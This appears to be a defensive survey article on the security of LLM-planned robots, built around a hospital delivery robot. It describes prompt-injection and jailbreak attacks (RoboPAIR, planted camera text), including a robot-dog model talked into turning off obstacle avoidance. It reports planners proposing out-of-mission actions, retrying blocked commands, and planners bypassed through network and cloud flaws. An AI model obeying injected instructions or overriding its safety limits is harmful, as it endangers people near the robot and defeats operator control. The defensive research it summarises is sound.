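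The gate checks scope before it requests approval, so supervisors, who make mistakes when they get too many requests, don't see requests for actions outside the mission. If a supervisor has a 90% chance of catching each bad request, an attacker who sends ten has about a 65% chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated this problem with an attacker who fully controlled the model. When a human reviewer was the only defence, the attacker always succeeded in causing a severe action. Automatically denying every request after the first in each episode reduced the attacker's success rate to 17.3%. With the task-bound gate in front of the reviewer, no severe action succeeded. The reviewer's error rates were assumed, so these percentages don't predict how often hospital staff would fail, but the simulation supports putting the gate before the reviewer.

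### A log that reveals later changes

AuthGuard-R records each decision in an audit log. Each entry's fingerprint L<sub>i</sub> also covers the previous entry's fingerprint:

L<sub>i</sub> = H(L<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ mission ‖ i ‖ action ‖ state ‖ time ‖ decision ‖ evidence)

Changing, removing or reordering an old entry therefore changes every fingerprint after it. An attacker could recalculate the whole chain to hide the change, so the system periodically signs the latest fingerprint or stores it with a separate trusted service. An attacker could still alter entries made since the last fingerprint was signed or stored.

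If a package did arrive at Station 103, the hospital could check the log for a signed mission that allowed the delivery and for the gate's decision. If the log contained neither, investigators would have reason to suspect that a command had bypassed the gate. This check works only if the gate recorded events correctly. The log may also contain patient locations and other private details, so it needs encryption and access controls.

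### What the proof guarantees

Chepuri and Srivastava prove that AuthGuard-R is sound, meaning that it accepts an action only if a validly signed mission permits it. The proof assumes that the attacker controls the planner completely and has seen many signed missions. To get an unauthorised action accepted, this attacker would have to forge a signature or find two different missions with the same fingerprint. With current cryptography, both should be practically impossible:

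chance of bypassing the gate ≤ chance of forging a signature + chance of finding matching fingerprints

The proof also assumes that the scope check makes no mistakes. It therefore shows that misleading the planner isn't enough to bypass a correct gate, but it can't show that a particular hospital's gate is correct.

The check also depends on other parts of the system. The attacker must not have the signing keys or be able to alter the gate, its clock or its record of completed missions. If a crash restores an old copy of that record, a completed mission could become active again. The normaliser must describe actions accurately, and the robot must locate itself correctly. A robot at Station 103 that computes its position as Station 101 could deliver the package to the wrong place even though every check passes.

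The proof covers the mission as signed, including any mistakes in it. If the nurse confirms the wrong station, AuthGuard-R will enforce that choice.

### Tests with two planners

The researchers built a prototype in about 1,800 lines of Python. They first gave it eleven unauthorised actions directly, without a language model. These included changing the destination or object, entering another area, using a mission on the wrong robot and repeating a completed mission. They also gave it seven legitimate actions.

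| System | Unauthorised actions allowed | Legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 11 of 11 | 7 of 7 |
| Safety check only | 11 of 11 | 7 of 7 |
| AuthGuard-R and safety check | 0 of 11 | 7 of 7 |

The researchers chose attacks that satisfied the safety check's rules, so the check allowed all of them. The result therefore doesn't measure how often real attacks would pass a safety check. The breakdown by attack type covers only ten of the eleven attacks, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

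They then ran 240 live trials with two planners, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. Each planner received an approved mission and an observation with instructions planted in, for example, camera text or transcribed speech. In half the trials, the instructions came from fixed templates and grew more forceful over up to three rounds. In the other half, a second copy of the same model read the planner's last response and rewrote the attack. The table shows how many times out of ten each planner proposed an action that violated the mission.

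| Attempted change | Claude, fixed | Claude, adaptive | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different goal | 0 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Unapproved tool or sensor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Different object | 10 | 7 | 10 | 2 |
| Observation posing as a mission update | 0 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Entry to another area | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Excessive setting, such as speed | 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Total out of 60 | 11 (18.3%) | 12 (20.0%) | 50 (83.3%) | 36 (60.0%) |

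The planners deviated from the mission in 109 trials, and AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 actions. Claude resisted most kinds of attack but was easily made to take the wrong object, so even a fairly resistant planner needs the AuthGuard-R gate. The gate applied the same rules to both planners, regardless of how well each resisted attack.

The adaptive attacks were designed to persuade the planner, and the attacking model didn't use the gate's responses to look for a gap in its rules. The attacks also tried to push the planner outside the mission, where the gate is strongest, rather than make it do harm within the mission. The researchers haven't yet connected AuthGuard-R to a full robot simulator or a working ROS 2 robot. The seven legitimate actions are too few to show how often AuthGuard-R would interrupt real deliveries. How much confidence 109 rejections justify is a separate statistical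 question.

### The missing battery condition

The gate accepted one wrong action during an early Claude run. The researchers meant the mission to let the robot return to its base only when a trusted sensor reported a low battery, but they left out that condition. When the planner proposed returning to base, the gate correctly followed the mission as written and accepted. After the researchers added the condition, they resubmitted the action and the gate rejected it. The reported totals list no accepted violations, so they don't count the original error.

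If a mission leaves out a necessary permission, the robot stops during an ordinary delivery and someone notices. A missing restriction doesn't affect ordinary deliveries, so it may remain hidden until an attacker uses it. Testing a mission therefore has to include actions it should forbid.

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated missing rules for software agents whose model an attacker controlled. They scored the worst result of each attack from 0 to 10. The average was 0.69 with every rule present, 1.62 when each rule had a 20% chance of being missing, and 3.21 when the chance was 40%. The exact scores depend on the researchers' scale, but a gate with some rules missing still prevented much of the harm.

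A nurse can't be expected to find every missing condition among 13 fields before each delivery. The hospital could have specialists write and test a template for routine deliveries, leaving the nurse to choose the package, destination and deadline. The confirmation screen would need to show only those choices and any unusual permissions. This would reduce the nurse's work, but an error in the template would affect every delivery until someone corrected it.

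### Freedom within the mission

Even a well-written mission leaves the planner some choices, and an injection can influence them. The planner might take a slower permitted route, wait until just before the deadline or keep asking for help. If the mission lists its actions and regions separately, releasing the package in the public corridor could satisfy both lists. The guard in the example mission prevents this by allowing release only at Station 101.

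A gate also can't reliably check the content of messages that the mission allows. In Aljumaily and colleagues' tests with real models, all the attacks that passed the task-bound gate targeted one task, in which the agent was allowed to write a status report and the attacker made it report false information. A hospital robot with permission to send messages could similarly be made to tell a nurse that it had delivered a package that was still in its compartment. Checking that claim would require something beyond the mission's list of permitted actions, such as a separate sensor on the compartment.

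The choice of destinations shows what the hospital gains and loses by making a mission broader.

| Destinations in the mission | A false notice names Station 103 | Station 101 really closes |
|---|---|---|
| Station 101 only | The gate rejects the diversion | The robot waits for a new mission |
| Station 101 or 103 | The gate accepts the diversion | The robot can go to Station 103 |
| Any nurse station | The gate accepts it, as it would any other nurse station | The robot can go to any open station |

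AuthGuard-R lets a mission include alternatives if the operator signs them in advance. For example, the nurse could approve Station 103 as a backup, to be used only if the hospital's scheduling system lists Station 101 as closed. The robot could then adapt to a real closure without waiting for the nurse, but the printed notice alone would not satisfy the condition.

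## What do physical safety checks add?

A signed mission can allow the robot to drive down the public corridor, but it can't show whether a patient is standing there. A separate program therefore compares each proposed action with limits on the robot's motion and with current sensor readings. The limits are the same whoever gave the order, so this check can block a dangerous action even if an attacker has misled the planner or a nurse has signed the wrong mission.

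### Limits on speed and distance

The simplest check compares a command with a numerical limit, as ROSClaw's validator does for speed. Cardenas and colleagues also disabled service calls and changes to settings on the wheeled robot, because a planner could otherwise use them to get around the speed limit. An optional guard blocks forward motion when the laser scanner detects something within 35 centimetres.

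The team gave four models ten prompts that urged them to break the limits, and repeated each prompt several times. The table shows how often a model responded with at least one forbidden action.

| Planner | Wheeled robot | Four-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 12% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 34% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 48% | 54% |

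On the wheeled robot, Llama proposed forbidden actions almost five times as often as GPT-5.2 under the same limits. The gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude could be due to chance. Cardenas and colleagues report that ROSClaw blocked every forbidden action, but they identified these actions by searching the log for blocks, so they would have missed any that got through.

Telling the planner its limits helps a little. When the researchers removed the numerical limits from GPT-5.2's prompt but kept enforcing them, its rate on the wheeled robot rose from 9% to 12%. Some models also responded poorly to blocked commands. Llama kept sending the same blocked command in 31% of its failed tasks, and ROSClaw did not limit retries.

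A fixed speed limit ignores how close people are. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) gives a rule for the minimum distance between a robot and a person:

d(t) ≥ v<sub>max</sub> × T<sub>stop</sub> + d<sub>offset</sub>

Here d(t) is the distance at time t, v<sub>max</sub> is the highest speed at which the two could approach each other, and T<sub>stop</sub> is the delay before the robot starts to brake. The last term allows for braking and might be 1.5 times the robot's longest braking distance.

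Suppose the robot and a patient approach each other at 1 metre per second each, the delay is 0.2 seconds, and the robot needs half a metre to brake. The rule then requires a separation of 1.15 metres. But a robot that brakes evenly over half a metre takes one second to stop, and a patient who keeps walking covers another metre in that time. The two would collide unless they started at least 1.9 metres apart, so the braking allowance has to include the person's movement.

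Some checks correct a command instead of rejecting it. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, do this with a control barrier function, h, which measures how far the robot is inside its safe area. Their system, CORE, chooses the command closest to the original one that satisfies this condition:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

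The function α is zero at the edge of the safe area and grows with distance from the edge. If α(h) equals h, a robot half a metre from the edge may approach it at up to 0.5 metres per second, and a robot at the edge may not go any further.

### Rules about the order of actions

Other dangers depend on what the robot does over a whole task. Engineers can write rules about this in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. For example, "never go to region 1" becomes:

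G(!goto(region_1))

G means "at every step", the exclamation mark means "not", and goto(region_1) is true when the robot carries out a command to drive to region 1. Two more symbols, F for "at this step or a later one" and → for "if … then", can express a rule that the robot must close its compartment after opening it:

G(open(compartment) → F(closed(compartment)))

Software turns each formula into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. Each proposed action moves the automaton to a new state, which shows whether the plan still complies. This step doesn't need a language model.

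The formulas can permit more than their writers intended. The second rule lets the robot drive around with the compartment open, provided it closes the compartment before the task ends. The first prohibits region 1 as a destination, but the navigation software might still route the robot through it. *GARV* (2026) checks all the routes that an action allows and reports any that would break a rule.

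In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) tested whether such rules work better when enforced outside the planner than when included in its prompt. People wrote the rules in English, a language model translated them into formulas, and experts checked the translations. When the planner proposed a forbidden action, the system blocked it, explained why and prompted the planner for another. The table shows the share of runs in which a GPT-4 planner broke no rules, first on simulated household tasks and then on a real Spot robot.

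| Where the rules were | Simulation | Spot |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 30% | Not tested |
| In the prompt | 56% | 34% |
| In Safety Chip, translations unchecked | 94% | Not tested |
| In Safety Chip, translations checked | 100% | 100% |

Spot completed its task in 98% of runs with either the prompt or Safety Chip. With more than five rules in the prompt, the planner broke at least one every time.

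The 100% scores show that the robot followed the written rules, not that the rules covered every danger. The simulator supplied the true state of every object, and the Spot trials assumed no mechanical failures.

### RoboPAIR's attacks on three robots

Those tests did not include attacks on the planner. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) introduced RoboPAIR, an automated jailbreak method for robots, and tried it on three systems. They asked each system for seven harmful actions, five times each.

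| System | Attacker's access | Plain request succeeded | RoboPAIR succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Dolphins, a driving model | Full | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot with GPT-4o | Partial | 1 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Unitree Go2, a robot dog with GPT-3.5 | Voice commands only | 3 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

Dolphins produced only driving plans, while an attack on the Go2 counted as a success only if the robot physically carried out the action. The language models in these robots are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

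A safety check can't protect people from a misled planner if the planner can disable it, and this design fault could affect a robot with any planner. The functions available to the Go2's language model included a switch for obstacle avoidance. Robey and colleagues got the model to turn obstacle avoidance off, after which the robot would collide with obstacles in its path.

### How RoboGuard checks a plan

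Several of the same researchers then built RoboGuard, a defence against these attacks described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025). RoboGuard turns general rules such as "do not harm others" into specific ones for the robot's current surroundings.

A second language model receives the rules, a list of the robot's functions, and the robot's map, which records regions, objects and the connections between them. The model uses these to write temporal-logic formulas that name particular places and objects. It never receives the user's request, so an attacker can't use the request to manipulate it directly.

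Ordinary software then runs the planner's proposal through the automaton. A plan that satisfies every formula goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes one that does. Ravichandran and colleagues say the repaired plan follows the original as far as safety allows, but their published algorithm returns either the original plan or one based on the safety rules alone. One forbidden stop could therefore keep the robot from finishing the rest of its task.

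The formulas change as the robot explores. In one real-world trial, the attacker wanted the Jackal to find and hit a person. The map contained nobody at first, so RoboGuard let the robot look around. Once the robot added a person to the map, RoboGuard wrote a new formula and blocked the collision.

The next table shows the share of attacks that led to an unsafe plan being executed in simulation, with 210 trials for each attack.

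| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared against the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, adapting to RoboGuard's decisions | | 2.5% |
| The same, with access to the map | | 2.9% |
| The same, with access to the formulas | | 3.8% |
| The same, with access to both | | 5.2% |

On the real Jackal, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none with it. The robot completed every safe task in both settings, but each environment had only ten, and most involved finding or inspecting something. These tasks are too few and too narrow to estimate how often RoboGuard would interrupt a hospital's deliveries.

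Each check took one extra model call and about 4,330 tokens. The researchers didn't convert this into seconds, but at the speeds Cardenas and colleagues measured, the call would add one to three seconds whenever the plan changed. The model's written reasoning accounts for some of the tokens, but leaving it out raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 12.8% in the office-building tests.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard always enforces its formulas. The successful attacks worked because the second model had left out a necessary formula or written the wrong one. It sometimes had to recognise, for instance, that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool.

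RoboGuard did much worse in a test by Obi and colleagues, accepting 39% of unsafe commands and rejecting about a quarter of safe ones. In a separate simulation, it accepted 28 of 30 hazardous tasks, many of which were dangerous because of missing information or later consequences. One task was to deliver a bottle without knowing its contents. Obi and colleagues had designed a competing system and chose the tests, which also differed from the attacks RoboGuard was built to stop. Still, the results show that a safety check can be good at blocking jailbreaks and miss ordinary hazards.

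### Contracts that last through the task

The competing system, SafeGate, uses fixed rules to decide whether to authorise a command. For each task it accepts, it also writes a contract with three kinds of condition. The examples here are invented for the hospital robot.

| Condition | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Throughout the task | Speed stays below 1 metre per second |
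| Guard | Before a particular action | The robot has parked before it opens the compartment |
| Abort condition | If it ever becomes true | A person is touching the robot's arm |

Before the robot moves, software predicts the state after each step of the plan. If a step would break the contract, the planner gets a limited number of attempts to fix that step, and SafeGate rejects the task if they all fail. During the task, a monitor checks the guards and abort conditions before each action, and the invariants and abort conditions after it. Any violation halts the robot, and the monitor rejects all further actions, so the planner can't override the halt.

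These checks happen between actions, but driving the length of a corridor may count as one action. If a patient steps out while the robot is moving, a faster safety mechanism has to respond. A permanent halt could also leave the robot blocking a doorway. Obi and colleagues report only qualitative results from a real robot, so we don't yet know how much the contracts help during movement.

SafeGate can also ask for more information, but it did so for only 28.3% of the commands that the researchers labelled ambiguous. GPT-4o, which was too cautious with safe commands, did so for 91.3%.

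### When the check gets it wrong

The delivery to Station 103 is safe but unauthorised, so it could pass every check in this section. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) separates three aspects of robot safety: whether an action is physically acceptable, whether it suits the situation and whether it matches what people intended. Speed limits and collision checks address only whether the action is physically acceptable.

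A safety check can also block useful work because its information about the surroundings is wrong. CORE, for example, divides the floor into squares and counts how often its camera data marked each one as safe or unsafe:

estimated chance that a square is safe = safe observations / all observations

The robot may enter a square only if this figure reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose a shiny patch of dry floor looks wet in two observations out of ten. The estimate is 80%, so a 90% threshold closes the square and may block the corridor. A 70% threshold leaves the square open, but lets the robot go through a puddle if the floor really is wet. Someone who wants to stop the robot can exploit a high threshold, much as attackers exploit false spoken warnings.

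CORE's guarantee also depends on spotting a hazard before the robot reaches it. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 30 trials with a four-legged robot, the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or misplacing the boundary. None came from CORE failing to enforce a correct boundary.

Some hazards don't appear on a map of objects. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a robot moving a lamp whose cord is caught around a glass pitcher. The arm never touches the pitcher, so a collision check passes the movement, but the cord pulls the pitcher off the table. They propose that a robot that can't see where the cord goes should look from another angle or ask someone before moving the lamp.

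A check that uses a vision-language model, as CORE does, may be misled by the same signs as the planner. A laser scanner doesn't detect text, so it is a useful second source of information about whether something is in the way.

### Stops that work without the language model

A robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel 1 to 3 metres while waiting for a language model's answer. An emergency stop can't wait that long, and ROSClaw has a separate stop command that works regardless of the planner. The criteria in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of models for factory robots, also include supervision by independently certified controllers and safety overrides that only authorised operators can use.

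A rated safety controller meets a defined standard of reliability. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* lists the levels that the 2025 standard for industrial robots accepts. One option requires a probability of dangerous failure below 4.43 × 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour, or roughly one failure in 257 years of continuous operation. RoboGuard let through about one RoboPAIR attack in 43. The first figure concerns equipment faults and the second deliberate attacks, so they aren't directly comparable, but RoboGuard's record gives no reason to trust a language model with the emergency stop.

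The ISO standard *Robotics* (2025) would not cover the hospital robot, because it excludes healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public. However, ANSI, the US standards body, says the same safety principles can be used for non-industrial robots.

A stop can be unsafe even when the check that triggers it is independent of the planner. Tsai and colleagues cite a test in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilting the water by 22.3 degrees and spilling it. When the controller allowed for the liquid's movement, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the tilt fell to 5.3 degrees. The excavator that lost permission mid-swing also did better with a controlled stop than a sudden freeze. Industrial practice also distinguishes between types of stop. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, the 2025 standard's "normal stop" should not release the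 load by accident, and is meant to discourage people from using the emergency stop for routine purposes.

Before setting off, the robot could store a stopping motion suited to its load, so that conventional software can stop the robot without using the planner. A person would still need an emergency stop for when spilling the load is the lesser harm.

Tsai and colleagues assume that the planner and other task software cannot bypass the safety mechanism. ROSClaw's validator meets that condition only for commands that pass through ROSClaw. If another program sends velocity commands directly to the wheels, the robot needs a speed limit in the motor controller.

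## Can an attacker bypass the language model altogether?

An attacker can bypass the planner if the robot has another route to its motors. The gate, which compares proposals with the signed mission, can't reject a command that never reaches it. It protects the robot only if every path to the motors passes through it, which security engineers call complete mediation. On the hospital robot, the other paths might include the technicians' remote control, the maker's phone app and cloud service, a web page for changing settings, and any program that can publish motion messages on the robot's network.

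### Motion messages that skip the planner

If the hospital leaves the network's security features off, an attacker with a laptop on that network can join as a node and publish velocity commands to the wheels, because ROS 2 subscribers don't check who sent a message. The attacker doesn't need a printed notice or persuasive sentence, and the planner's log will contain no trace of the attack. Dorzhiev's false range readings required the same kind of access, but they misled the planner instead of bypassing it.

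*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two attacks on a commercial robot, Unitree's Go2, that did not involve a language model. Version 1.1.7 of the robot's software accepted unauthenticated messages over DDS (Data Distribution Service), the messaging standard that ROS 2 normally runs on. An attacker could use these messages to gain root access, which is full administrative control of the robot's computer. In version 1.1.11, altering the saved actions in the robot's phone app had the same result.

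### What SROS2 checks

DDS has its own security standard, and SROS2 is the set of tools that ROS 2 developers use to apply it. Macenski and colleagues describe three functions:

- Authentication establishes the identity of each program on the network through digital signatures.
- Access control limits which other programs it can discover and which topics it can use.
- Encryption keeps outsiders from reading messages or replaying recorded ones.

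According to *SROS2* (2022), the tools create a certificate authority, a key holder whose signature the robot's programs trust. Each enclave (one or more programs that share an identity) gets its own key pair and a certificate signed by that authority. The developer writes permissions in ordinary ROS 2 terms, and the tools convert them into the form DDS needs. By default, the tools set DDS to encrypt all traffic.

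The next table shows invented permissions that would force motion commands on the hospital robot through the gate.

| Program | May publish | May receive |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Proposed actions | Camera text, status reports |
| Gate | Approved actions | Proposed actions, the robot's position |
| Navigation software | Wheel velocities | Approved actions, range readings |
| Laser scanner | Range readings | Nothing |
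| Wheel controller | Wheel-sensor readings | Wheel velocities |

With these permissions, the attacker's laptop couldn't join the network, because it has no valid certificate. A misled planner could still publish proposals, but it couldn't send velocity commands to the wheels.

The permissions only help if they are this narrow. SROS2 can generate a list of permissions automatically by observing a running robot. This saves work, but the list would also include any unnecessary connection that was active at the time, so someone should review it before using it.

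Overly broad permissions can let an attacker use one robot's credentials to control another. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that each Shark robot vacuum had its own certificate for connecting to a cloud service, but a certificate taken from one vacuum could be used to send commands to others in the same cloud region. A researcher tested this on two vacuums and gained remote control of the second. SharkNinja, the maker, fixed the permissions on its servers in July 2026. The vacuums didn't depend on SROS2 for this connection, but a careless SROS2 permission file could contain the same mistake.

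### What a valid certificate can't show

An SROS2 certificate identifies a program, not the nurse who made the request or the mission the nurse signed. When the planner reads the notice and proposes Station 103, SROS2 correctly accepts the message because it comes from the real planner, on a topic the planner may use, with valid encryption. The gate therefore also has to check the requester's role and the signed mission.

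Certificates also can't protect against an attacker who controls a computer that holds a permitted key. Someone with root access to the navigation computer could send velocity commands under the navigation software's identity, and the wheel controller would accept them.

SROS2 has had design flaws too. Deng and colleagues found trouble with withdrawing permissions, and *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* lists weak separation between parts of a system, which can let information leak between them.

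No published count appears to exist of how many working robots have SROS2 switched on. According to the same survey, which gives no percentage, many research and operational deployments skip the setup entirely because engineers must create a certificate for every participant, write two kinds of security file and distribute the authority's credentials. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, puts much of the blame on robot makers for leaving security to users. A hospital should therefore check the settings on its own robots before relying on them.

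A developer can put a restricted gateway between remote operators and the ROS 2 network. Schott, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *ROS2 Connect*, built a server that exchanges robot data with a client only after the client presents a valid token. It then relays only the topics, services and actions the developer has listed in advance. In tests over a real internet connection, it was faster than three existing alternatives, but the researchers report no attacks on it. The server controls only the traffic that passes through it, so a laptop on the robot's local network could still publish wheel commands unless SROS2 or another control prevented it.

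### Security flaws in Unitree robots

Researchers have disclosed several serious vulnerabilities in Unitree's robots. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches says researchers concentrate on these robots mainly because they are affordable and easy to get. The number of disclosures therefore doesn't show that other makers' robots are safer.

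In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection used to set up Wi-Fi on Unitree's Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and its G1 and H1 humanoids. The robots authenticated users with secret keys built into their software, but those keys had become public. An attacker within Bluetooth range could gain root access. The published demonstration only restarted the robot, but Makris warned that an attacker could also steal data, block software updates and use one robot to infect others nearby. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 7.3 out of 10 and states that all Unitree models use software derived from the same code, which helps explain why the flaw affected both humanoids and four-legged robots.

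The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had finished most of the fixes and would release them soon.

An attack presented in December 2025 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany, began with the language model. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao described how a single spoken or typed sentence jailbroke the AI agent on a Unitree humanoid and led to root access. Combined with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, this gave them full control of internet-connected robots, including live camera video and the speaker. According to their abstract, the cloud flaw exposed any connected G1, and the complete attack worked on any connected Unitree robot. The abstract doesn't mention a response from Unitree.

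After gaining root access, the attacker no longer needed to manipulate the agent. The attacker would also have controlled any gate on the same computer, so the gate needs to run where the planner's software can't alter it, preferably on a separate computer.

In August 2026, Laflamme disclosed two more flaws, this time in the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that an attacker could exploit one from a connected network and the other from within Bluetooth range. Either could give the attacker root access to the computer that controls the robot's walking. Any gate that checks the planner's proposals comes before that computer, so the attacker's commands would never pass through the gate.

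Laflamme warned that an attacker could spy through the camera and microphone, replace the robot's AI models or disable collision detection on a machine weighing about 40 kilograms. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a compromised G1 could also attack others within Bluetooth range. Laflamme tested this with only two robots in one room, so it is unknown how far such an attack would spread.

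The Bluetooth attack depended on an authorisation flaw in Unitree's cloud service, which checked that a user had a valid account but not that the account owned the robot whose key the user requested. Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published, and paid a $5,000 reward for the two reports. Laflamme praised the company's cooperation, a clear change from the previous year.

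The cloud fix broke the demonstrated attack but left the faults in the robot's own software. The Hacker News noted that someone who already had the robot's key or an account linked to it could still use that route. Modern Robotics reports that Unitree released software version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not checked it. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another critical flaw in Go2 versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4, with a severity of 9.4 out of 10 and no known attacks.

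Other makers have similar problems. INCIBE has also published three flaws in the controller app for Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces. According to Modern Robotics, anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without logging in, then steer the robot or trigger its emergency stop. Another flaw let an attacker cut off the real operator. INCIBE's advisory reported no fix.

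A database that the Robotic Hacking Community launched in December 2026 suggests that such openings are common among known robot flaws. An attacker could exploit 167 of its 255 robot-specific flaws (65.5%) over a network without logging in or any action by the user. Only 127 of the flaws (49.8%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software. These figures cover publicly reported flaws, so they don't measure what share of robots is vulnerable.

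### Changing the robot's instructions through its settings page

An attacker can also leave the planner in place and replace its system prompt. Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots*, tested this on the Reachy Mini Lite, a small social robot from Pollen Robotics. The owner can change the robot's "personality", including the system prompt, on a web page served by the computer that runs the robot. That computer sends the prompt to a language model in the cloud. In the tested version, once the owner started the page, other devices on the network could open it without logging in.

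The researchers first tried to manipulate the model through conversation, then went directly to the settings and to the program that stores the robot's memories.

| Target | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with the model | 11 | 0 |
| Settings, from the same computer | 1 | 1 |
| Settings, from another device on the network | 1 | 1 |
| Memory storage | 4 | 4 |

Changing the settings took less than two seconds and made the robot answer in French in one test and Spanish in the other. The new instructions remained after a restart. The researchers suggest that an attacker could use this access to spy on people nearby through the camera and microphone, or to have the robot manipulate residents of a care home, but they tested neither.

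The researchers acknowledge that the 11 failed conversations are weak evidence that the model resists prompt injection, because they wrote the prompts by hand and ran no automated attack. One attempt also partly worked, since the model accepted the speaker's false claim to be an administrator and saved it to memory. The researchers counted this attempt as a failure because nothing harmful followed in that session, but a saved claim can influence later sessions.

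The memory program's description told the model not to save sensitive data, but no software enforced this. When the researchers called the program directly, it stored a Wi-Fi password, a home address, a health diagnosis and part of a payment-card number.

Training a model to rank instructions wouldn't stop the settings attack and might make it more reliable, because the training teaches the model to give the system prompt high priority. Akingbola and colleagues add that a guardrail that trusts the system prompt could inherit the attacker's instructions. A gate that enforces a separately signed mission would still reject a forbidden action, as long as nobody can change the gate's settings from the same page.

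Many business and guest networks block direct connections between wireless devices, which would stop the attack from another device. But a person on the robot's network could open a malicious web page that saved a new personality on the robot without their knowledge. In the tests, the page could save the personality but not activate it.

The researchers examined 59 public code projects to see whether other developers make the same mistake. Twelve were genuine applications for robots or similar systems, and 11 of those were still available for a full check. Ten let anyone who could connect change the system's state without logging in, and one of these accepted motor commands. The result shows that the mistake is easy to make with these web tools, but it doesn't measure how many commercial robots contain it, because the twelve were hobby and student projects.

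### Remote tool servers without a login

If an MCP server exposes the robot's functions and accepts any caller, an attacker can call the driving function directly. Huang, Dai and colleagues found missing permission checks in published server code. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for servers running on the internet and confirmed 7,973.

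| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

OAuth is a standard that lets a person give one program access to their account on another service without sharing the password. The researchers tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. The most common kind, found in 96.6% of the servers tested, involved how servers let new client programs register automatically. Many of the flaws could expose private information or let an attacker take over an account.

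Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, though one exposed more than 5,000 customer records. The 119 servers exclude 316 that outsiders couldn't test because of strict company access controls, so better-protected servers may be under-represented. The study didn't single out servers that control robots, but it does show that a server's use of OAuth is poor evidence that the server is secure.

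### What the gateway must control

For complete mediation, the hospital has to make the gate the only place from which the motors accept commands. An attacker shouldn't be able to imitate, reconfigure or replace the gate.

Each robot and each program should have its own credentials, so that a key stolen from one doesn't work on the others. The planner should not have access to the gateway's key, which is ideally kept in a chip that signs messages without revealing it. Any service that hands out a robot's keys must check that the requester has authority over that robot, which Unitree's cloud service originally failed to do.

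The hospital needs equally strict control of the configuration, including the system prompt, role tables, mission templates and speed limits. Akingbola and colleagues recommend requiring a login for every change, keeping the settings page off the network by default, and alerting the operator when a setting changes. They also propose a keyed fingerprint for each personality file, so that software can detect unauthorised edits. The hospital could also require two people to approve changes to the gateway's rules, since one change could affect every later delivery.

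Updates can replace the gateway, so the robot should install only software that an approved publisher has signed. ROS 2 developers often rely on packages from strangers. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) counted 74.7 million downloads of ready-made ROS software images, of which 7.6 million (10.2%) came from outside the major verified publishers. The study doesn't suggest that these images are malicious, but an attacker could distribute a compromised one the same way. Refusing all updates would be worse, because the robot would keep flaws that its maker had already fixed. The hospital can test each new version on one robot before installing it on the others.

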